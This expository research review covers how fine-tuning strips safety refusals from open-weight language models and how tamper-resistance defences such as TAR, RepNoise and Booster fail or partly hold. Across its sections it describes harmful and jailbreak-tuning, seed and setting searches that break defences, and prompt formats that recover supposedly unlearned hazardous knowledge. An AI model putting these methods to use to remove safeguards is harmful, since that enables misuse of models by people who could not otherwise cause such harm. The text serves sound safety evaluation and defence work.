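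### Newer models and different kinds of harmless data

Alpaca and Dolly are general datasets, whereas most companies fine-tune on narrower ones. In *Accidental Vulnerability*, Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about law, cybersecurity and electrical engineering, then attacked it with three automated jailbreak methods. The average success rate of the attacks was 18.8% before fine-tuning. It rose to 20.0% after fine-tuning on the engineering questions, 20.4% after Alpaca, and 21.7% after either law or cybersecurity. Two deliberately harmful datasets raised it to 42.5% and 61.7%.

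The published percentages are consistent with a test of 80 requests, so the largest rise for any single attack on the specialist models, five percentage points, amounts to four requests and could be due to chance. Pandey and colleagues also looked for dataset features that predict vulnerability, and found correlations with text toxicity and answer length. But they had only six datasets, two of them harmful, so these correlations may mostly reflect the difference between harmful and harmless data.

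Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a much more alarming result for the same model in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned it on only 100 Alpaca examples, and the attack success rate on the 330 requests from 2023, now a benchmark called HEx-PHI, rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. They also gave two versions of the model extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. Both versions started at 0%, but fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples raised their rates to 85.7% and 59.6%, respectively.

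The two studies differ in their tests and in how hard they trained the model. Guo and colleagues updated every parameter for five epochs, with a step size two and a half times the one Meta recommended for Llama 2. Pandey and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices, and they stopped once the loss had fallen to a set level. When Guo and colleagues used LoRA on 100 examples, their attack success rate was only 2.4%. Their full fine-tuning also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. They call this loss of general ability mild, but a company would probably notice it. "Ordinary fine-tuning" therefore covers a wide range of treatments, and the harshest ones produce the most striking results.

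The choice of fine-tuning examples also affects how much safety a model loses. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared random examples from the Dolly dataset with statistical outliers from the same dataset. Llama-2-7B-Chat had an average harmfulness score of 1.18 out of 5 before fine-tuning and 1.21 after training on 100 random examples. After training on 100 outliers it scored 3.71, slightly worse than the 3.55 it reached after training on 100 openly harmful examples. Harmfulness still rose significantly when outliers made up only 1% of a set of 2,000 examples. Standard toxicity filters flagged far fewer outliers than harmful examples, so a provider that screens its customers' data for dangerous text would probably miss most of the outliers.

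Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, found that fine-tuning on questions that ask for lists was unusually damaging to safety. After they fine-tuned a safety-trained 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on 100 such questions from the Alpaca dataset, 69.67% of its answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 64.00% after training on 100 harmful examples. On a 13-billion-parameter version, the harmful examples did more damage, with 73.33% of answers unsafe compared with 67.67% for the list questions.

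### Refusals that depend on the opening words

One explanation for the damage starts from how a language model writes. It produces an answer y to a request x one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Safety training may mainly change the model's probabilities for the first few tokens of an answer, so that its response to a harmful request begins with something like "I can't" and the rest of the refusal follows. If the answer began "Sure, here is" instead, the model would tend to go on to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning data consists of requests that get a direct answer, so fine-tuning on it could undo the protection by changing only how answers begin.

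Guan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on random sets of 100 examples, grouped by answer length. Training on answers of fewer than four tokens produced exceptionally high harmfulness scores on a test limited to one category of harmful request. They attribute this to the whole training signal falling on the opening tokens when answers are that short. The model also became less useful and answered harmful questions in only a word or two, which limited the practical harm.

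To test the idea in reverse, Guo and colleagues took models that had stopped refusing many harmful requests and made each answer start with a fixed apology, without changing any parameters. For the version of Llama with 10,000 examples of extra safety training, the attack success rate fell from 59.6% to 2.1%. For the version with 256 examples, it fell from 85.7% to 34.9%. The opening words clearly matter a great deal, but something else must explain why about a third of harmful requests still succeeded against the second version. The larger safety dataset may have taught the model to continue a refusal more reliably once it had begun.

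### A few sensitive parameters and a broken route to refusal

Earlier researchers had argued that a small number of neurons, layers or directions in parameter space control refusals. If so, fine-tuning could ruin a model's safety by disturbing only that small part of it.

Guo and colleagues measured how concentrated this sensitivity is. For each of 100 harmful requests, they calculated gᵢ, the slope of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to a block of parameters. They then found the sharpness of the block,

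max over v of (1/N) Σ (gᵢ · v)², where v has length 1 and N is the number of requests.

This shows how strongly a small step in the most sensitive direction, v, changes the probability of refusing. Before the extra safety training, the most sensitive direction in each block accounted for about 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. But some of this concentration in one direction may come from the test material, because refusals resemble one another more than science answers do.

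They also propose that after fine-tuning, the information that a request is harmful survives inside the model, but the last layers no longer turn it into a refusal. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness in part of the final layer had increased by a factor of 11.2 for refusals, compared with 1.2 for science answers. A parameter change of the same size could then change the log-probability of a refusal by about √11.2, or 3.3, times as much as before.

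Sharpness may be a result of the lost refusals as well as a cause. The slope of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is 1 − P, where P is the token's probability. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of a refusal's first token from 0.99 to 0.2, the slope rises from 0.01 to 0.8. Sharpness would therefore tend to rise after the refusals disappeared, whatever the cause. This doesn't explain why sharpness rose only in the last layers, so the measurement still gives some support to the idea of a broken route.

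The researchers also converted the model's internal signals at each layer into the tokens it would produce if the calculation stopped there. In the safe model, refusal tokens became more likely than compliant ones near the end. In the fine-tuned model, support for refusal still grew through the middle and late layers, but support for compliance grew earlier and stayed ahead.

Finally, they copied internal signals from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the signal at the final layer closed 96.9% of the gap between the two models in how strongly they favoured refusal. This is weak evidence about where the damage lay, because the model turns the final layer's signal directly into the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal in any case. The smaller effect of copying signals from earlier layers is more informative. The result is roughly the reverse of what Shafahi and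 colleagues found in hardened image classifiers, where the early layers provided most of the robustness and the last ones could be replaced safely.

Fine-tuning can remove most of a model's refusals even without examples that conflict with its safety training. Guo and colleagues contrast their account with another popular one, in which the damage comes from a few harmless examples that happen to push the parameters directly against that training. They fine-tuned the original Llama-3.1 model on the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, according to two published ranking methods. The attack success rate was 52.7% with one method and 66.7% with the other, compared with 76.2% for random examples, so conflicting examples do seem to make the damage worse.

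### A safe region, and the direction of the drift

Other researchers picture the safe model as being in a "safe basin", a region of parameter space where small changes do little harm to safety. Safety falls sharply once fine-tuning moves the parameters outside it. This would help explain why large gradient steps are dangerous and why the same data can badly damage safety in one experiment but not in another.

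*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* followed models throughout fine-tuning to see when safety was lost and which way the parameters had moved. It first defined a danger direction, V, by training a copy of the safe model on harmful answers and subtracting the original parameters from the new ones. At each step t of ordinary fine-tuning, it calculated

d(t) = (pₜ − p₀) · V / ‖V‖,

which is the distance the parameters had moved in that direction. A safety direction, which came from giving another copy more safety training, served as a comparison.

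Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples moved it consistently in the danger direction and hardly at all in the safety direction. The model first moved quickly in the danger direction, from 0 to about 6, while its safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The movement then slowed, but the safety score dropped below 1, as one would expect if the model had left a safe basin. The same drift appeared in three models on two datasets, but the edge of the basin wasn't always sharp. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its safety declined more evenly.

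The danger direction may capture the form of training as well as danger, which could explain part of its overlap with ordinary fine-tuning on Dolly. The direction came from training the model to give direct answers to requests, and fine-tuning on Dolly does the same with harmless requests. The safety direction came from a different method, which trains on preferences between answers. However, moving the parameters along the danger direction made the model steadily less safe, so the direction has at least something to do with safety.

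A better test is whether the drift predicts which data will do damage. The researchers scored each training example's risk by whether a gradient step on it would move the parameters more towards danger than towards safety. They then divided 5,000 Dolly examples by score into five groups of 1,000 and fine-tuned a separate model on each. The table gives the attack success rates in percent, using the better of two danger directions.

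| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.27 | 29.45 | 10.18 | 7.27 | 2.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.82 | 57.27 | 37.45 | 5.27 | 4.73 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.27 | 14.73 | 5.45 | 2.55 | 0.36 |

These differences are far larger than the nine-point spread between seeds. Across models, datasets and danger directions, the rate fell from each group to the next in 10 of 12 tests. Scores from Qwen3-8B also worked for the 32-billion-parameter version, where the rate fell from 28.91% in the riskiest group to 2.00% in the safest. Direction therefore seems to matter, although it is unclear exactly what it measures.

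### Falling back towards pretraining

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* describes an account that its proponents call elasticity. Pretraining uses far more data than safety training, so safety training may move a model only slightly from its pretrained state. Any further training would then tend to move the model back toward that state, and the effect should be stronger when the safety dataset was small.

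The experiments by Hsiung and colleagues allow a rough check, although they had a different purpose. Companies rarely publish their safety data, so the researchers built their own safe models by training a pretrained version of Llama 2 on ordinary instructions mixed with up to 7,774 safety examples. They then fine-tuned these models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries. A version trained without safety examples gave unsafe answers to 63.33% of harmful requests, which can serve as the unhardened score, B. The last two columns show surviving protection, calculated as (B − H′)/(B − H). The two smaller safety sets are random samples.

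| Safety examples | Unsafe before fine-tuning (%) | Unsafe after Alpaca (%) | Unsafe after SAMSum (%) | Protection left after Alpaca | Protection left after SAMSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,774 | 3.33 | 32.33 | 29.67 | 52% | 56% |
| 5,000 | 6.67 | 41.33 | 36.67 | 39% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 21.67 | 56.33 | 48.67 | 17% | 35% |

The models with more safety data started out safer and also kept a larger share of their protection. This fits the elasticity account, but also almost any other account in which more safety training makes refusals stronger. Of Guo and colleagues' two versions of Llama with extra safety training, the one with the larger dataset also did better after fine-tuning.

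### Resemblance between the safety data and the customer's data

Hsiung and colleagues propose that safety training is less durable when its examples resemble the customer's fine-tuning data. They suggest that safeguards built from a narrow range of examples are more likely to collapse when later training uses similar examples. To test this, they chose 5,000 safety examples that were either most or least similar to the later task, as measured by the model's internal signals. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers after fine-tuning.

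| Model and later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar | All 7,774 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 44.67 | 41.33 | 39.67 | 32.33 |
| Llama 2 7B, SAMSum | 39.00 | 36.67 | 35.67 | 29.67 |
| Llama 2 13B, Alpaca | 52.84 | 53.33 | 48.67 | 38.00 |
| Llama 2 13B, SAMSum | 80.33 | 76.33 | 70.00 | 53.33 |

The safety data least similar to the fine-tuning task gave the safest model each time, but most of the differences are small enough that a change of random seed could produce them. The largest difference, 10.33 points, was also partly present before fine-tuning, when the 13B models with the most similar safety data were already less safe on average, at 16.67% against 10.33%. Using all of the safety data helped more than choosing it carefully. A developer also can't easily choose safety data that differs from every customer's task, though Hsiung and colleagues suggest that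 a provider could keep several safe models and offer each customer the one whose safety data least resembles the customer's own data.

### Where the explanations agree and disagree

The explanations based on opening words, a few sensitive parameters and a broken route can all be true. The last layers determine the first token of the answer, so a small disturbance there could change the opening and therefore the whole response. The explanations based on a safe basin and on drift in a dangerous direction can also both be true, since the basin's edge may be closer on one side than on the others.

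If the basin were equally wide in every direction, any two datasets that moved the parameters equally far should do equal damage. The results from the five groups of Dolly examples are evidence against a basin of this shape, although the comparison would be more reliable if all five models had moved the same distance.

Elasticity and dangerous drift predict different parameter movements. If the model were springing back, its parameters should reverse the path they took during safety training, but the measured movement along the safety direction stayed close to zero. However, that direction came from extra training on a model that was already safe, and the developer's original safety training may have moved the parameters in a quite different direction. A proper test would need the checkpoints from before and after the original training, which are available for some open models.

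Researchers also disagree about which harmless data should be most dangerous to fine-tune on. Hsiung and colleagues expect trouble from examples that resemble the safety data, while Guan and colleagues expect it from examples outside what a safe model normally handles. Neither rule seems general. When *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* used Guan and colleagues' method to rank Alpaca examples for Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning on the group ranked riskiest led to an attack success rate of 2.91%, while the group ranked safest led to 25.82%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Guan and colleagues designed their method to pick out a hundred extreme examples, not to rank a whole dataset.

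### Limiting how much fine-tuning can change

If safety is lost when the parameters move too far or the last layers become too sensitive, a developer could restrict the changes, as LoRA does. ASAM looks for parameters where small changes have little effect on the loss. Guo and colleagues compared both methods with full fine-tuning on Alpaca. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1 had an attack success rate of 6.2% and an MMLU score of 68.6%, while Qwen2.5 had an attack success rate of 7.3% and an MMLU score of 74.3%.

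| Model and method | Attack success, 100 examples (%) | Attack success, 5,000 examples (%) | MMLU, 100 examples (%) | MMLU, 5,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full | 75.4 | 71.2 | 55.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ASAM | 63.3 | 68.5 | 59.6 | 35.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 2.4 | 44.8 | 68.2 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 63.6 | 57.9 | 69.7 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ASAM | 32.7 | 60.3 | 73.3 | 61.9 |
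| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 4.5 | 9.1 | 74.2 | 71.7 |

LoRA did better than full fine-tuning on every measure here, preserving both knowledge and safety. Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left Llama's knowledge score barely above the 25% it could get by guessing. ASAM helped much less than LoRA even though it is designed to reduce sharpness, which is some evidence against an explanation based on sharpness.

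LoRA's protection weakened as the dataset grew, especially on Llama. Guo and colleagues attribute this to small changes that accumulate until they overwhelm the mechanism behind refusals, an explanation closer to the cumulative drift account. The models in the table of risk groups all used LoRA, and it failed to protect them too. LoRA is probably more reliable for a company with a few hundred examples than for one with many thousands.

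### Adding safety examples to the customer's data

The simplest remedy is to mix safety examples into the customer's data, so that fine-tuning also trains the model to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2023 when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. Adding 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples lowered the rate of the most harmful answers from 31.8% to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. All three rates were still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning, and the differences between them are too small to show that 500 examples work better than 1,000.

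Hsiung and colleagues got better results on their 7B model with the full safety dataset. They compared plain refusals, which made up 3% of the fine-tuning data, with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment, which teaches the model to associate a secret phrase with safe answers. The safety examples for Backdoor Enhanced Alignment made up 1% of the data. In the table, usefulness is a score out of 10 for general conversation, and summary quality measures overlap with human-written summaries.

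| Safety data added | Unsafe after Alpaca (%) | Usefulness after Alpaca | Unsafe after SAMSum (%) | Summary quality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.33 | 5.96 | 29.67 | 51.02 |
| Plain refusals | 21.67 | 5.66 | 2.67 | 51.22 |
| Secret phrase | 3.67 | 5.26 | 2.00 | 50.22 |

Both methods made the summarising model about as safe as it had been before fine-tuning, with almost no loss of usefulness. Safety was harder to restore after fine-tuning on Alpaca. The secret phrase worked much better than the other method there, but usefulness fell by 0.7 points, though it varied by similar amounts between otherwise comparable models. The phrase has to be in the prompt when the model runs, so this protection depends partly on the surrounding system. Someone who copies the parameters without knowing the phrase doesn't get the full protection.

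The wording of the safety examples also matters. Guan and colleagues found that as few as five safety examples reduced the damage from their outliers. Adding more examples of explicit refusal helped further, but adding more from another collection, in which many answers were neutral, could make the model slightly worse.

A company could also use the scores from *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* to leave out the riskiest examples in its own data. Whoever calculates the scores needs access to the parameters of the model or a similar one, and must first build the danger direction. The remaining data must still teach the task. The safest fifth of Dolly may be enough for general instructions, but an insurer can't simply drop the claims letters that score as risky.

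### Restoring refusals afterwards

If fine-tuning only breaks the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, a repair should need very little data, because the model doesn't have to relearn what is harmful. Guo and colleagues found that after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both Llama and Qwen. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, 50 safety examples were enough. These results are strong evidence against the idea that fine-tuning erases the model's knowledge of what is harmful.

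The repair had little effect on Llama's scores on most of the reported ability tests. The exception was the fully fine-tuned version with 10,000 examples of extra safety training, which lost 10.6 points on a test of yes-or-no questions. But all of these tests ask the model to choose between fixed answers, so they wouldn't reveal whether it had started refusing harmless requests, which even ten examples of refusal might teach a model to do.

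Even after a repair restores the score to 0%, the refusals may be as easy to remove as before. The two versions of Llama with extra safety training also scored 0% before fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples undid most of that training. An insurance company that fine-tunes its model every month on new claims letters would have to repeat the repair each time, then test the repaired model on both harmless and harmful requests.

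## Models trained to resist deliberate changes to their weights

The insurance company wants its model to refuse harmful requests and will repair the refusals if fine-tuning damages them. Someone else may download the same model and fine-tune it to remove the refusals. Ordinary safety training does little to prevent this. In 2023, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals.

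Open-weight release is the hardest test of hardening through parameters because the attacker controls everything in f(x; p, s). The developer's filters and monitoring aren't included in the download, so any protection has to be in p, which the attacker can edit. The attacker can work in private, retry after each failure, and share a successful copy with people who couldn't have made it themselves. The developer can't recall or fix the copies. Closed models face a milder version of the problem when developers let customers fine-tune them, and the full version if someone steals the parameters.

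No defence can hold against unlimited effort, since an attacker with enough computing power could train a dangerous model from scratch. Developers of tamper-resistant models therefore assume that an attacker has limited resources, and try to build safeguards that would take more than those resources to remove.

### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker who could afford between 1,000 and 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. Their method, TAR, is the one that kept about 81% of its protection in Che and colleagues' tests but produced a model that could barely write. It applies adversarial training to parameters. The inner loop for image classifiers alters pixels, and TAR's inner loop alters a copy of the model:

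1. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard. To suppress hazardous knowledge, for example, they train it so that dangerous text produces random internal signals.
2. The training program copies the current parameters p and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The copy now has parameters p′ = p + Δ.
3. The program calculates how badly the safeguard has failed in the copy, using a tamper-resistance loss L_TR, and finds the direction in which p′ would have to move to reduce that loss.
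4. It does the same for other simulated attacks, which use different data, and averages the directions.
5. It calculates a second loss, L_ret, on harmless text with the original parameters. This rises if the model predicts ordinary text less well or if its internal signals drift away from those it had after step 1.
6. It discards the tampered copies and takes one gradient step on the original p, to lower both losses.

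The program repeats steps 2 to 6, 750 times in the main experiments. The whole procedure looks for

min over p of λ₁ · E_a[L_TR(a(p))] + λ₂ · L_ret(p),

where a is an attack that turns p into a(p), and the two weights λ set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

A small change to p also changes each of the 64 simulated steps that follow, so by the chain rule the true slope is (I + J)ᵀ∇L_TR(p′), where J describes how Δ responds to p. Calculating J through 64 steps of a large model may be infeasible, so in step 6 TAR leaves it out and applies the slope at p′ directly to p. This makes the training practical, but each update doesn't account for how it will change the simulated attack.

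The choice of L_TR turned out to be crucial. An obvious option is to make the attacker's own training loss as high as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learnt to make the loss shoot up during the attacker's first few steps, after which the attacker recovered. They had more success by maximising entropy,

H = −Σ P(t) log P(t), summed over every possible next token t,

which is highest when the model considers all tokens equally likely. If there were only four possible tokens, H would be 1.39 with each at 25% and about 0.17 with one at 97% and the others at 1%. With this loss, the tampered copy eventually stayed uncertain about dangerous text throughout the simulated attack.

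#### The original results

The 2024 paper claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguards even after thousands of fine-tuning steps, and reported tests against up to 28 attacks, some lasting 5,000 steps. A later version reports up to 26 attacks, which last 500 steps by default. The table compares the later version's results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with those of RMU, an earlier unlearning method. Scores are percentages on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%.

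| Hazardous subject | No defence | RMU, before → after attacks | TAR, before → after attacks | General knowledge, no defence → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

TAR kept about 83% of its protection on biosecurity by the formula (B − H′)/(B − H), compared with 14% for RMU. But it lowered the general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 points.

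TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. Across five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded an average of 63.9% of the time against the TAR version of Llama and 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. The figures for hazardous knowledge are also averages over all the attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that TAR was less reliable against LoRA and similar methods, and against some step sizes not used in training. They expected later researchers to fix these weaknesses easily.

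### Small changes that reversed the results

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retested TAR's biosecurity version and a similar defence called RepNoise, which trains a model so that harmful questions produce internal signals resembling random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that a protected Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of harmful answers. The retests used the developers' released models and mostly stayed within each defence's own threat model.

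They first repeated the original attacks with different random seeds. The original RepNoise test had always presented the training examples in the same order, so it gave the same result every time. With shuffled examples and five runs, the most successful run at two of the three step sizes left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one after the same attack. The original TAR paper had reported that two of the three retested attacks failed completely and that the third partly restored the biosecurity score, to about 45%. In five runs of each attack, the best score was above 60% for all three.

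The developers had reported their results accurately, since all the published figures fell within the range of the new runs. But an attacker can run the same attack several times and keep the best model.

Qi and colleagues then replaced the developers' own fine-tuning programs with a widely used standard one, and the attacks became more successful and more consistent. This may be partly because the RepNoise program contained errors. For example, it trained the attacking model in part on the meaningless filler that pads examples to equal length. RepNoise's test questions were also unsuitable, because about three-quarters of them appeared in the data used for the defence and the attack.

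A slight change to the fine-tuning settings made the attacks on TAR even more reliable, with almost no extra computing. LoRA also largely broke TAR, as the original paper had found, but only two of that paper's 28 attacks used LoRA, so they had little effect on the average. If 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%, the mean is about 28%, which looks like a successful defence even though either of those two attacks defeats it.

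Even the wording around a question could affect a model's score. The first released version of TAR scored no better than chance on the biosecurity questions when the tester took the answer letter to which the model assigned the highest probability. When the questions came in Llama's usual chat format and a person or GPT-4o read the written answers, the same model scored above 45%. The model still had the knowledge, and an attacker could reach some of it without changing any parameters.

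TAR's developers released a second version without this weakness, but it often answered harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" with nonsense. Qi and colleagues tested it on a broad set of tasks, five times each. The table gives some of the average scores in percent. Higher is worse in the last two rows.

| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | With TAR, second version |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 65.7 | 55.0 |
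| School mathematics | 74.4 | 4.8 |
| Programming | 54.7 | 21.1 |
| Unsafe requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 22.2 | 32.2 |
| Most harmful answers (HEx-PHI) | 4.3 | 18.8 |

The original paper measured only the first row, which shows by far the smallest proportional loss. The last two rows suggest that training the model to resist tampering on one subject damaged its ordinary refusals on others, as fine-tuning on harmless data can also do.

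#### Why the defences gave way

Qi and colleagues found that the failed attacks on TAR had begun with a few enormous gradient steps, which probably changed the parameters so much that the model stopped working properly. An attacker who avoided this early instability could continue training as usual and recover most of the model's hazardous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues had seen a similar problem with their first choice of loss and thought that using entropy had solved it. The problem also resembles the obfuscated gradients of image defences, because TAR disrupted the attacker's usual method without removing the weakness.

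Qi and colleagues also tested the developers' claim that the defences had removed information from the models. If a model has lost some knowledge, fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain it shouldn't bring it back. But fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough for the RepNoise model to largely recover its ability to answer harmful questions. TAR's biosecurity score largely recovered after fine-tuning on text the developers had chosen as material to keep. Both defences therefore seem to have hidden the knowledge from particular tests.

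#### Advice for testing

Qi and colleagues recommend repeating every attack with several random seeds and reporting the worst result for the defence, since a developer can't control an attacker's seeds. Testers should use established software, measure a wide range of ordinary abilities and other kinds of safety, and be cautious about saying that a model has unlearned something. Developers should either search thoroughly through the attacks that their threat model allows or make more limited claims. A safe, for instance, can be rated to withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, which is useful to a buyer even though the safe isn't impregnable.

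They accept that TAR and RepNoise may still make attacks take more effort, and that a defence against accidental damage would be worth having even if it failed against deliberate attacks. Their results cover two early methods on small models, which is enough to disprove two claims but not enough for a developer to predict how other defences would perform.

### TamperBench

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a much broader comparison. It cites a review which found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences survive only several hundred when outsiders test them. Developers had also used different attacks and measures of harm, so their figures were not comparable.

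TamperBench applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Two kinds fine-tune the model on harmless data, either in full or with LoRA, and two do the same with harmful data. A fifth uses harmful data in several languages. Three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with jailbreak techniques. The last changes the model's internal signals while it runs, without changing its parameters.

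For each model and each kind of tampering, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. An automatic judge scored the answers to harmful requests on StrongREJECT, a scale from 0 to 1 that takes account of whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. The result for each model is

max h(a(p)) over all attacks a and their settings, subject to u(a(p)) ≥ 0.9 · u(p),

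where h is the harmfulness score and u is the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The condition excludes any attack that costs the model more than a tenth of its usefulness. Without it, the search could pick models that had stopped refusing but had also lost most of their ability. Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the search looked only for harmfulness.

All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the models, with an average score of 0.84. The other five attacks that fine-tuned models on harmful data did nearly as much damage, with averages from 0.76 to 0.82. Altering the internal signals did comparatively little damage to the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

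Larger models were no safer in a preliminary test with harmful LoRA fine-tuning. Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its 8-billion-parameter version, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter version. The searches for fine-tuning settings tried only 30 combinations.

#### Whether a developer's own training helps

Hossain and colleagues included both pretrained and post-trained models to test whether post-training makes a model harder to tamper with. For Qwen3, it seemed to help slightly. The post-trained 4-billion-parameter model had an average harmfulness score of 0.76 across the malicious attacks, compared with 0.84 for the pretrained one. In the Llama 3 family, the post-trained versions were usually more harmful than the pretrained ones after tampering.

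StrongREJECT's separate scores help to explain the Llama result. After tampering, the post-trained Llama models refused about as often as the others but gave better answers. Post-training had made them more competent assistants, which also made them more useful to the attacker. In Qwen, post-training was associated with more refusals and poorer answers to harmful requests. In some pairs, the worst-case scores differed by only a few hundredths, which is small given how much Fraser and colleagues' results varied with the random seed, so it would be unwise to choose a model on this basis.

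#### Damage from harmless data

Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness, with hardly any loss of ability. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's harmfulness score averaged 0.35 across the two harmless kinds of fine-tuning, far below its 0.85 for the malicious kinds. The search looked for the settings that did the most damage, so 0.35 is closer to what an unlucky company would get than a typical one. Testing the worst settings is still useful, because a company has no reason to look for safe settings and might choose bad ones by accident.

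One defence, CRL, reduced this damage. It uses the same idea as Circuit Breakers, training a model to keep its internal signals for harmful and harmless material apart. CRL lowered the average for harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 without reducing the MMLU-Pro score. It made no difference against malicious tampering, where the average was 0.85 with or without it. An insurance company might reasonably prefer the CRL version of Llama, but the developer of that version couldn't claim that it prevents misuse.

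#### The defended models

The 21 models included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using parameters released by each defence's developers. TAR lowered the worst-case score the most, by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, the TAR model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of this loss came from its failure to give answers in the requested form. When another language model graded the answers regardless of form, the score rose to 0.24, still only about half the undefended model's.

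The 0.12 difference may understate or overstate TAR's benefit. The difference was much larger with a second automatic judge, which gave TAR an average of 0.41 across the malicious attacks and the undefended model 0.76. But TAR's low starting score made the limit on lost usefulness stricter in absolute terms. Hossain and colleagues measured usefulness on 560 questions, so a tenth of TAR's 0.18 is about ten questions. A loss of 20 correct answers would have disqualified an attack on TAR but not one on the undefended model. A few questions could therefore decide whether TAR's most harmful result was eligible.

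Hossain and colleagues also built their own defended models by applying seven methods, with their developers' default settings, to three models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the methods (Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD) left the average malicious score within 0.04 of the undefended model's. Their own version of TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. The other two methods, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 0.4 to below 0.1, but the tampered models still averaged at least 0.70 for harmfulness.

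Default settings may understate how well a defence works if it was developed for other models or weaker attacks. CTRL's collapse, for instance, seems to come from the training data or settings, because plain fine-tuning on the same mixture did just as much damage. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested Booster and a version of TAR again. Booster simulates a harmful gradient step during safety training and penalises the model according to how much that step would help an attacker.

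The researchers first designed a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data, and found its most damaging settings. They then searched for the defence settings that best resisted it. Finally, they searched for the most damaging settings of both the weakened and the full-strength attack against the tuned defences.

| Tuned defence | Model | Change in harmfulness after the weakened attack |
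|---|---|---|
| Booster | Qwen3-8B | 0.56 → 0.07 |
| Booster | Llama-3-8B, pretrained | 0.56 → 0.41 |
| TAR | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 → 0.22 |

The full-strength attack still brought every defended model to at least 0.82. Tuning also reduced the loss of ability in five of six cases. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the MMLU-Pro score fell by 0.08 instead of 0.14.

Booster's result on Qwen is the most encouraging in the study, since 0.07 is close to complete protection against a realistic accident. A company that fine-tunes on thousands of customer messages could easily include a few harmful ones, and a provider that fine-tunes models for customers could limit the number of steps. Booster did far less for Llama, though, so a developer would have to tune and test it again for each model. An attacker with an open-weight model can also use more steps and more harmful data.

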